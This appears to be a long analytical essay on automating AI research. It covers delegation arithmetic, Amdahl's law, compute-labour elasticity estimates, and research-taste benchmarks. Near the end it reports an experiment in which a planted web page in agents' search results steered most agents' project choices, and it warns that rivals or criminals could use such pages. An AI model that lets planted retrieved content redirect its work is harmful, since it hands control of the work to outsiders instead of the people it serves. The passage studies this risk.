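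*O-Ring Automation*, by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, models what happens to a job when a machine takes over some of its tasks. In the model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole job, much as the failure of a rubber O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes some of them, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better.

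Say a research project has five tasks, and its quality is the product of the quality of each, where 1 is perfect. A researcher who splits the week evenly does each task at 0.8, so the project's quality is 0.8⁵ = 0.33. If an agent takes over three tasks at the same quality, and the extra time lifts the researcher's remaining two to 0.95, the project's quality becomes 0.8³ × 0.95² = 0.46, a gain of 41%. Good judgement also becomes more valuable. If choosing the question is one of the two tasks the researcher keeps, improving it by 0.01 adds 0.0049 to the project's quality, up from 0.0041 before.

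The agent doesn't have to match the researcher for this to work. In the example, its quality can fall to about 0.71 before the project turns out worse than if the researcher had worked alone. At 0.6, the project drops to 0.19.

The more doubtful assumption is that extra time improves the tasks the researcher still does. If those two tasks stayed at 0.8, the project would stay at 0.33 and the only gain would be free time. More time clearly helps with debugging, but it's much less obvious that thinking for three days about which question to study leads to a better choice than thinking for one. The researcher could use the time to start more projects instead, but those would also need chips.

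### When delegating a task saves time

Neither model shows whether a particular task is worth handing over, but a short calculation can. Suppose a task takes a researcher 4 hours by hand. Specifying it for an agent takes 20 minutes and checking the result takes 30, and if the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. These times are illustrative. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected human time in hours is

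0.33 + 0.5 + 4(1 − p) = 0.83 + 4(1 − p)

Delegation pays when this comes to less than 4 hours, which means when p is above 0.83 / 4, or about 21%.

That assumes the check catches every failure. Suppose instead that it misses a share m of them, and that each missed failure costs 20 hours later, because other experiments came to depend on a wrong number. The expected time is then

0.83 + (1 − p) × [4(1 − m) + 20m]

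EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the four success rates that the table applies to the same four-hour task. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. The rate was 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users, and 79% for monitoring training runs. For four- to eight-hour tasks, it was 13% in March.

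| Success rate | Hours if the check catches every failure | Hours if it misses 1 in 10 | Hours if it misses 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 46% | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 25% | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 13% | 4.3 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Rate needed to break even | 21% | 43% | 56% |

With perfect checking, delegation saves about an hour at 46% and ten minutes at 25%, but loses nearly 20 minutes at 13%. At 46%, missing one failure in ten removes most of the saving, and missing one in five makes delegation slower than working by hand. These figures don't show how often researchers miss errors, and the 20 hours is a guess. The comparison also slightly favors working by hand, because it assumes that researchers make no mistakes in their own work.

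A laboratory might not notice the loss for some time, because a researcher who misses an error doesn't redo the task and so finishes sooner. At 46%, with one failure in five missed, the task seems to take 26 minutes less than it would with perfect checking. The missed errors cause problems later, perhaps in somebody else's project.

The researcher in this example is still far from being a full-time director. When the agent succeeds 46% of the time, the researcher spends about 2.2 of the 3 hours redoing failed tasks by hand. The agent would have to succeed 93% of the time to reduce that share to a quarter. Even an agent that never failed would multiply the researcher's output on such tasks by at most 4 / 0.83 = 4.8, because someone would still have to specify and check each one.

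Researchers can save more time by steering the agent after a failure instead of giving up on it immediately. Suppose an hour of steering rescues half of the failed attempts. A failure then takes 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 hours instead of 4. With perfect checking, delegation now saves time even at a 13% success rate, where the expected time falls from 4.3 hours to 3.4. OpenAI's figures for unaided success are therefore a good measure of whether an agent can work alone, but they can understate its usefulness.

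Longer tasks can be worth delegating at lower success rates. If a six-hour task takes no longer to specify and check than a shorter one, the break-even rate drops to 14%. At March's rate of 13%, delegating it would have roughly broken even. By October, OpenAI's estimate for tasks of four to eight hours had risen to 35%, at which delegating the six-hour task would save an average of an hour and a quarter. But a longer task probably takes longer to explain and check, so the saving would be smaller.

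Friar's claim that more work becomes worth doing needs a different calculation, since nobody redoes an optional task by hand if the agent fails. If a task is worth V hours of a researcher's time, doing it by hand is worthwhile only if V is more than 4. With an agent that succeeds with probability p, the researcher risks only the 50 minutes (0.83 hours) of specifying and checking, so the task is worth trying if p × V is more than 0.83. V must then be more than 1.8 at a 46% success rate, 3.3 at 25%, and 6.4 at 13%. At 13%, the agent makes no additional tasks worth doing, because any task worth more than 4 hours is already worth doing by hand.

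Anthropic's staff estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude, including extra documentation, small tools and exploratory experiments. Over half the use in the pre-training team's agent sessions was for building new features, and much of that was running extra experiments. This supports Friar, but by its nature most such work is worth less than the time it would have taken by hand. METR (2026) gives the example of an interactive data dashboard, which a researcher can now build quickly but may not matter much to the project. Measures of time saved will therefore tend to overstate the gain in research.

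All of this counts only human time, not the cost of the agents. At $22 an hour, the agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment cost far less than a researcher. But Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, and at that price the time saved has to be valuable enough to justify the expense.

### Whether directing is a worse job

A researcher could get more done this way and still dislike the work. One of Anthropic's engineers, who had been programming for 25 years, called the change "the end of an era" and said that feeling competent at programming was a core part of their satisfaction at work. Another said that "spending your day prompting Claude is not very fun or fulfilling". Some engineers also missed having junior colleagues come to them with questions.

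Directing an AI system can also be harder than doing the work oneself. Some of the staff spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude, mostly because they had to clean up or understand code they had not written. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like one from a very talented junior engineer, with a problem that only someone with experience would have seen. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a similar shift, documented in a field report by OpenAI and academic partners. The agents updated and sped up old scientific programs, but much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results.

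People who like the new arrangement reply that agents mostly do the dull parts. On average, Anthropic's staff said they would not have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with Claude. One engineer had expected to feel scared or bored by now but was excited instead, saying, "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code". Others pointed out that programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and few want to go back to it.

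The difficulty depends a lot on which tasks people delegate. The employees who saved time seemed to be those who gave Claude work they could verify quickly. Wen and colleagues similarly say they spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them.

These replies are fairly convincing for people who can choose what to hand over, as Anthropic's staff could in 2025. Several said they kept the tasks they were excited about. A researcher whose laboratory expects everyone to run several agents at once may have to give up those tasks too. Even if people would not have enjoyed doing 44% of the work they shared with Claude, they might have enjoyed the other 56%.

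## The view that bottlenecks limit the gain

Saving researchers' time brings results forward by less than the time saved, because a project also has to wait for chips, runs, decisions and checks.

### The arithmetic of a partly automated project

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six spent on junior tasks such as writing code, fixing crashes and drawing charts, and four spent waiting for runs, choosing what to try and checking results. If agents make the junior tasks ten times faster, those six weeks shrink to 0.6. The project now takes 4.6 weeks, so it is 2.17 times faster (10 / 4.6).

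In general, let s be the share of the original time that goes on the tasks agents speed up, and k the factor by which they speed them up. Those tasks now take s/k of the original time and everything else still takes 1 − s, so

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can only partly run in parallel. As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − s). When s is 0.6, the project can become at most 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times faster.

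| Share of time on automated tasks | Tasks 2× faster | 10× faster | 100× faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

In the ten-week project, the four weeks of work that the agents don't speed up now make up 87% of the total time. Doubling the agents' speed would raise the overall speed-up only from 2.17 to 2.33, while halving those four weeks would raise it to 3.85.

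The result depends heavily on s, which is hard to measure. Anthropic describes setting direction as a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5%, and agents did everything else almost instantly, the speedup could be at most 20-fold. But s is a share of elapsed time rather than of work, and a one-hour decision may have to wait for a three-week run. The share of code that agents write is a poor guide for the same reason. METR (2026) calculates that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff merge implies only that their output more than doubled.

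The formula is too strict in one respect, because researchers can start a second project while they wait for the first, if chips are free. Once all the chips are in use, agents that prepare experiments ten times faster mostly make the queue longer. The agents also run on chips, so some of the extra labour may take chips away from experiments. Anthropic says that producing code and results "now costs almost nothing in human time" but still uses computing power. It also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

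Experiments already take most of the computing power that laboratories use for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to runs that did not directly produce a released model.

### Trading labour for computing power

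The fixed-share formula leaves no room for trade-offs. In practice, a researcher who thinks carefully about which experiment to run may need fewer of them, and one with plenty of chips can simply try everything. Economists describe such trades with a constant-elasticity production function. If L is research labour, including the agents' work, K is experiment compute and a is the weight on compute, then

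output = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ% more labour per unit of compute. At σ = 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, the Cobb–Douglas function K^a × L^(1 − a).

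In a hypothetical laboratory with one unit of each input and equal weights, agents multiply labour by ten while the chips stay the same.

- At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8.
- At σ = 1, output is the square root of 10, or 3.2.
- At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² = 4.3.

At σ = 0.5, more labour shrinks only the 0.5/L term. The 0.5 from compute stays, so output can't rise above 1 / 0.5 = 2. This is the fixed-share formula again, with s = 0.5. Every elasticity below 1 has a ceiling. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which rises from 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 to 5 at 0.7, 32 at 0.83 and over 1,000 at 0.91. There is no ceiling at elasticities of 1 or more.

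| Labour multiplied by | Output at σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1 | At σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 900 | 2.0 | 30 | 240 |

For a fourfold gain in labour, the elasticity makes fairly little difference. Even if labour and compute were perfectly interchangeable, ten times the labour would give only 5.5 times the output, because half the weight is on compute. So research speeds up much less than the tasks do, whatever the elasticity. The disagreement is about much larger increases in labour, where the elasticity determines whether the pace of progress levels off at twice the old rate or keeps rising.

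Equal weights are a convenient assumption. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the cost equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight is a third and the elasticity of substitution is 1, ten times the labour gives 10^(1/3) ≈ 2.2 times the output, compared with 3.2 times under equal weights.

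### Estimates of the elasticity

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to measure the elasticity in AI research. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When salaries rise relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that can easily substitute compute for researchers should buy much more compute per researcher. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that if salaries doubled relative to the price of compute, a laboratory would use about six times as much compute per researcher.

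They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, meaning runs close in size to the laboratory's largest training run. This gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If labour and compute have equal weights, ten times the labour would give 4.6 times the output at an elasticity of 2.58 and no gain at an elasticity of zero.

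The two estimates disagree because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on it, which makes computing look like a substitute for researchers. But the largest training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. If the price of computing halves while the largest run becomes ten times bigger, an experiment 1% the size of the largest run costs five times as much as before. By this measure, laboratories spent a larger share on experiments even as the price rose, as they would if researchers' work couldn't replace experiments.

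So the same spending data support either conclusion, depending on whether researchers need large experiments. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. They had somewhat better data for the first estimate, but if its model were right, adding the size of training runs to it should not have changed the result.

The weakest figure in the data is the amount of compute each laboratory used for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Any other constant ratio would give the same estimates, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, because a fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes.

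The first estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. It ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, but fell to 0.89 when they calculated that price differently. A value just below 1 would make the inputs complements, although the margin of error includes 1. The practical difference would be small, because at 0.89 the ceiling is still in the hundreds and ten times the labour would still give 2.9 times the output.

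Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive and offers no new estimate. Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey might not help much, because few managers could judge the small difference in output between a low and a high elasticity. With equal weights, doubling the researchers multiplies output by 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 1.46 at an elasticity of 2.

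A newer figure, from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Tadepalli borrowed it from a model of the wider economy and applies it to substitution between research tasks, leaving experiment compute out entirely. It therefore can't settle the dispute about chips, but it does show how much the fixed-share formula depends on fixed proportions. In Tadepalli's model, if AI labour on the automated tasks becomes unlimited, research can speed up by at most

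(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

With 60% of tasks automated, the maximum gain is 2.5 times at an elasticity of substitution of zero, but 10.5 times at 0.61. The maximum is higher because a laboratory can use more automated work to reduce the work left to people. For instance, agents could analyse a result in ten ways before a meeting so that people spend less time arguing about it.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, relies on a guess, not an estimate, of how labour and compute combine to produce research. It multiplies labour^0.55 by compute^0.45, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 1. If Anthropic's staff worked four times as fast with the same compute, research would go about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff do not provide,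 so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. To double overall progress, staff would have to work 5.3 times as fast.

Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it was seeing. Because Anthropic had reported an uplift of about four, Redwood Research takes this to mean an uplift of roughly 40, which it thinks is far too high. With equal weights and the same one-third for training runs, a figure of 40 would imply an elasticity of about 0.6. The choice of elasticity therefore determines whether Anthropic was already close to its threshold for dramatic acceleration or still far from it.

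A ceiling as low as 2 now looks doubtful. According to Globaia, METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as in 2024 and most of 2025, mostly because of AI. A ceiling of 2 would leave almost no room for further gains.

### The 900-fold scenario

Researchers who run experiments also expect compute to be the main constraint. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about an extreme scenario. Thirty AI copies with the same skills replace each person at their company, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast, which multiplies the company's cognitive labour by 900. Experiment compute keeps growing at its recent rate, and the company gets additional chips to run the copies.

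The researchers thought AI progress might become 2 to 20 times faster. The table converts their answers into multiples, and its last two columns cover only the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | A past project | Overall progress | If experiments had no bugs | If experiments were as small as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5–3× | 1.3× | 1.05× |
| 2 | 2–10× | 3.3× | 1.5–2× | More than from removing bugs |
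| 3 | 8–11×, possibly far more | 20× | 2–5× | 10× |
| 4 | 10× | 2.5–10× | 2–5× | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | No estimate | 3–10× | 1.05× | 1.15–1.2× |

One researcher said experiments were already waiting for compute, so abundant labour would not bring an enormous speed-up. Another listed many things worth improving, from the model's design to the choice of data, but said testing them would still take compute. Coordination was also a worry, since the AI copies might create work for one another by "all having to review each other's pull requests", or proposed changes to the code.

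Researcher 4 expected the gains to shrink over time. The first three years' worth of progress would take less than four months, but ten years' worth would take three or four years. This fits the idea that abundant labour quickly uses up the improvements that need little testing and then has to wait for experiments.

With equal weights, speed-ups of 2 and 20 from 900 times the labour correspond to elasticities of roughly 0.5 and 0.93. The true elasticities may be somewhat higher, because part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which the scenario did not change. Still, most of the answers are far below the 30-fold speed-up that an elasticity of 1 would give.

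Five people are too few for the range to mean much, and the interviews took place in March 2024, before coding agents were very useful. The interviewers found the participants through their own professional networks and thought the group best represented researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. That makes the low answers more striking, since most of the group still expected at most a tenfold gain from 900 times the labour.

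### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Better-designed experiments could yield more knowledge from the same compute, so the amount of compute may not fix how much researchers can learn. Agents could catch subtle bugs, stop hopeless runs early and avoid experiments that answer the wrong question. The interviewees disagreed widely about how much this would help. One thought that near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", while another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value and that the agents would find more of them. Large runs would probably benefit least, because researchers usually fix most bugs in smaller runs first.

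Smaller test runs would help for a different reason. The low estimate of the elasticity rests on the assumption that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. If they could learn as much from runs a thousandth of that size, they could do a thousand experiments with the compute now needed for one. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this would not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change them, agents would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

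Some historical evidence suggests that small runs are enough. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the number of near-frontier experiments the world's chips can support has fallen significantly over ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero.

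Some methods, however, work only at large scale. One interviewee said that training on human feedback, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have helped GPT-1 or GPT-2. Tadepalli cites Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that most of a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Changes that help equally at every size account for a factor of only about 2.6. Small runs can still be useful for studying the scale-dependent changes, but researchers would need runs at several sizes to show how the benefit grows.

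K may not stay fixed if researchers find ways to save compute. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. If effective labour doubles as well, output doubles at any elasticity, and the ceiling no longer applies. But a laboratory would probably also use the new method to train a more capable frontier model with the same chips. Whitfill and Wu therefore say that better algorithms do not increase the number of near-frontier experiments. The gain from saving compute thus depends on how large experiments need to be, as does much of the dispute.

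Reorganising the work would change the elasticity itself. Most economic estimates cover only the first year or so after a change in inputs, and estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. One explanation is that firms need time to find methods that suit their new mix of labour and capital. Forethought argues that fast-thinking AI systems might do this in days or weeks. They could also shift towards work that needs few chips, such as fine-tuning or improving prompts and the software around a model. One interviewee thought fine-tuning was limited more by talent than by compute. Another option is to allocate chips and staff better. One interviewee thought this could make a project 10 to 100 times faster, while another thought it "doesn't matter very much".

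Forethought concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would matter little until labour had grown enormously. This understates how much output varies within that range. With equal weights on labour and compute, a thousand times the labour multiplies output by about 10 at an elasticity of 0.83 and by 32 at 1. Forethought also warns that economists usually estimate elasticities from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, so both sides are guessing when they apply these estimates to a 900-fold increase.

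Most of these calculations also treat AI as additional workers, not smarter ones, as Forethought points out about economic estimates. It cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median estimate was six times faster. If agents became that good at choosing experiments, they would get more useful results from the same chips, but they would also be doing much of the director's job.

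## The view that directing research will be automated too

Some researchers and forecasters think people will direct AI research only temporarily. In their view, people do this today only because agents learned to write code before they learned to decide what the code should test.

### Why directing may be a passing stage

As agents take on longer tasks, they also take over some of the direction. A researcher who delegates an 80-hour project in two-hour pieces makes 40 decisions about what to do next. If an agent can take on the whole project, the researcher decides once and the agent makes the other 39 decisions. OpenAI's agents are still far from handling a project of that length, though their success rate on four- to eight-hour tasks more than doubled between March and October 2026.

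Laboratories also seem able to train models to choose experiments, because the results of past experiments can be used to grade a model's predictions. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model is given a research goal and two ideas and predicts which idea will do better on a benchmark. After training on such pairs, models with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, beat frontier models at this task.

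Someone had already come up with both ideas, though. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) treats choosing a project's next direction as a separate task from forecasting results, and a director has to do both.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) go further in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, suggesting that current agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them. Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, inventing training methods and scoring them on several benchmarks. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for fixing one fault. Together they covered seven of the ten. On average, the agents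 took six hours to beat the best human idea. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

Loosely worded starting points did help in the earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues. This may be because each agent got a different one, which kept the group from converging, whereas Chen and colleagues gave each run a single starting idea. The newer model in the later experiment may also have needed less help.

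The comparison gave the agents an advantage over the human researchers. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per fault and kept the best, while the researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas. People also chose the faults and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues interpret the comparison as evidence for a division of labour in which people decide what to measure, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

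### OpenAI's goal for March 2028

OpenAI has described its goal for March 2028 in several ways. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a plan for a fully autonomous AI researcher by that date that could run independent research projects. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it aims to safely build "an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, and that it was making strong progress towards creating one by March 2028. Elsewhere, OpenAI more modestly expects that AI systems may by then be doing "a significant fraction of our research" alongside its own researchers.

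A person who writes the research agenda would satisfy the condition of human supervision, but so would one who only approves an agenda that an AI wrote. OpenAI could therefore meet its goal even if the researcher's role changed from directing research to approving it.

Laboratories don't seem to have automated the direction of research. Planning is still a small part of what OpenAI's agents write. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR assessment that found no sign of agents setting the research agenda or deciding budgets at any of four frontier laboratories.

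### Tests of research taste

The best evidence that models can choose experiments comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). *TasteVal* gave eight research problems, such as selecting pre-training data, to 20 AI models and 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem. Each person or model could only describe experiments and interpret the reports. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran the experiments on one GPU for up to 40 hours.

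The score, called the compute multiplier, is the computing time the best expert needs to reach a result divided by the time a model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The multiplier of frontier models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

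The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. So the recent jump is mostly in how quickly models get to results an expert could also reach.

The problems were also tidier than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule for four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores. Models were also worse than the experts at recognising when a gain was due to luck. The strongest experts first measured how much identical runs varied and later ignored any single gain smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

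An AI classifier found no newly invented component in any of 540 final submissions from the models. The experts' submissions had none either. Most people and most of the better models combined published methods, which may be the only approach that succeeds within 40 hours on one GPU.

When Jaffe and Sherburn then put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI progress, the probability that better taste alone would keep AI progress accelerating, without more chips, rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that taste improves as fast in a frontier laboratory as on their small problems. They didn't test whether models can pick problems worth solving.

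Kanke comes closer to testing that. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five cheap follow-up experiments per paper, predicted the results and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, and AI auditors judged them.

The proposals were fairly good, and 194 were sound, valuable and new. An agent's top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the one the agent had written first. Ranking therefore added little, though the agents may still have taste, since an agent may well write its best idea first. About 5% of the experiments opened a new direction. Kanke's auditors were also language models and may share the agents' blind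 spots.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses human researchers as the standard, comparing more than 90,000 proposals by agents with papers that people later published in 2026. The agents often picked similar problems but proposed similar methods much less often, and groups up to 17 times larger still levelled off well below the human level. The weakness of this test is that an agent would get no credit for an idea better than any in the published papers.

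In work that Kanke summarises, Si and colleagues found that experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than human ones, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. This makes *TasteVal*'s result more persuasive than any ranking of untested proposals. Models can now compete with experts at choosing the next experiment on a fixed problem with a clear score, but there is little evidence that they can choose the problem itself.

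### Agents that choose the same projects

A laboratory with thousands of agents also has to consider which projects they choose as a group. Suppose one project has a 50% chance of working and another has a 40% chance, and extra agents don't improve either. If every agent picks the better project, the chance of at least one success is 50%. If they split between the two, it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) warns that a firm can improve its ranking of projects and then put too much of its laboratory capacity into the top one. Improving the agents' taste makes this concentration worse if they all share the same taste.

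*Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes an experiment in which Averroes Labs let 120 frontier AI agents each choose their own AI safety project. Their choices overlapped about as much as if they had been split evenly over 60 projects. A weighted random draw reduced the overlap to that of an even split over about 890 projects.

A figure of 890 is possible for 120 agents because it measures crowding, not the number of projects. The 120 agents form 120 × 119 / 2 = 7,140 pairs. If each agent picked at random from 60 equally popular projects, about 119 pairs would share a project. With 890 projects, about 8 would.

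For the draw, an agent divides its field into five to ten options and lists a few example projects under each. It weights each option by how much promising work it contains and has a random number generator pick one. It divides that option in the same way and continues until it has a single testable question. The randomness matters because agents that listed options and then took their favourite did not choose clearly more varied projects than agents with no help. Averroes Labs could not measure how much worse the drawn projects were than the agents' favourites, so it is unclear how much research gains from the extra variety.

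The same crowding appears in other experiments. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas with five models. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas, and closer to the literature the agents started from. For one of Kanke's papers, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, whether they worked alone or in teams. In *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents improved a small language model without seeing each other's work. Five of them found within two experiments that halving the batch size helped, and duplicates used about a third of the budget.

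Variety seems to be useful as well as scarce. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) found that agents with more varied ideas did better on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competition problems. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that a single agent also tends to get stuck on one family of ideas. The remedy was to make several copies of the agent, keeping its files but clearing its conversation history, and after a while continue from the best copy. Across 13 tasks, this scored 66% higher than one long run with the same computing power.

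Crowding is therefore a weak argument for keeping human directors permanently, because a shared list of results or a random draw can reduce it. For now, people are a good source of variety, and according to Fantl they spread out far more than agents do.

Fantl's later work gives a different reason to keep a person involved. Averroes Labs wrote a web page recommending the draw, put it in the search results of about 5,300 agents and tested some 50 versions. With only the title changed, 15 in 16 GPT-6 Astra agents followed the advice, up from 4 in 20. The advice was harmless, but a competitor or a criminal could try to steer a laboratory's research in the same way.

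### Decisions with slow results or no score

Training a model to choose experiments requires many outcomes, but the most important decisions produce few. GRPO, the training method described earlier, compares several attempts at the same task. Eight full runs of a *TasteVal* problem cost about $800 in GPU time at $2.50 an hour. If scaling up a training recipe uses $5 million of computing power, eight attempts cost $40 million, and the laboratory may wait months to learn which was best.

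This scarcity affects people too. A senior researcher may see only a few dozen very large runs in a career and still has to decide about the next one. An AI system could learn from the records of every run in the laboratory, including many that no single person has studied. Slow outcomes make directing hard to automate by trial and error, but that doesn't mean people will remain better at it. Much depends on whether taste learned on small experiments carries over to large ones, which *TasteVal* does not test.

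Research that has no score to judge it by is a more serious obstacle. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses two case studies to argue that existing evaluations cover narrow tasks with easily verified answers, while AI research is much broader. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that public benchmarks measure. They contrast these with problems such as finding out what a model knows but does not report, where a person could misjudge the work and miss an agent's error.

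Agents can still carry out the steps of directing such research. In *A Society of Researchers* (2026), groups of agents submitted about 150 proposals, a panel scored them, and a few dozen won grants. No person took part between the opening of each call for proposals and the first project reports. But the resulting papers have not yet been reviewed externally, so it is hard to tell whether the panel chose well. The agent that judged boldness gave far lower scores than the agents that judged method and value, which could mean that few proposals were bold or that this agent was too harsh.

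*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which people kept more control over the direction of the research. Thirty-five human laboratories set the topics and budgets, and their agents wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. The agents reliably checked results when they ran the code but produced few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) similarly reports that the research was rigorous but still needed human guidance.

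### Keeping people in charge on purpose

Even an AI with excellent research taste could not discover by experiment what a laboratory's research should aim to achieve. For example, whether a laboratory should use its chips to build a more capable model or to make its current one safer depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. People may want to keep making that decision themselves, even if an AI could better predict the consequences.

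The laboratories' leaders said much the same in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that the challenge is to automate research "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". OpenAI also wrote that it should not necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, and that the decision must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices.

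OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman and published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

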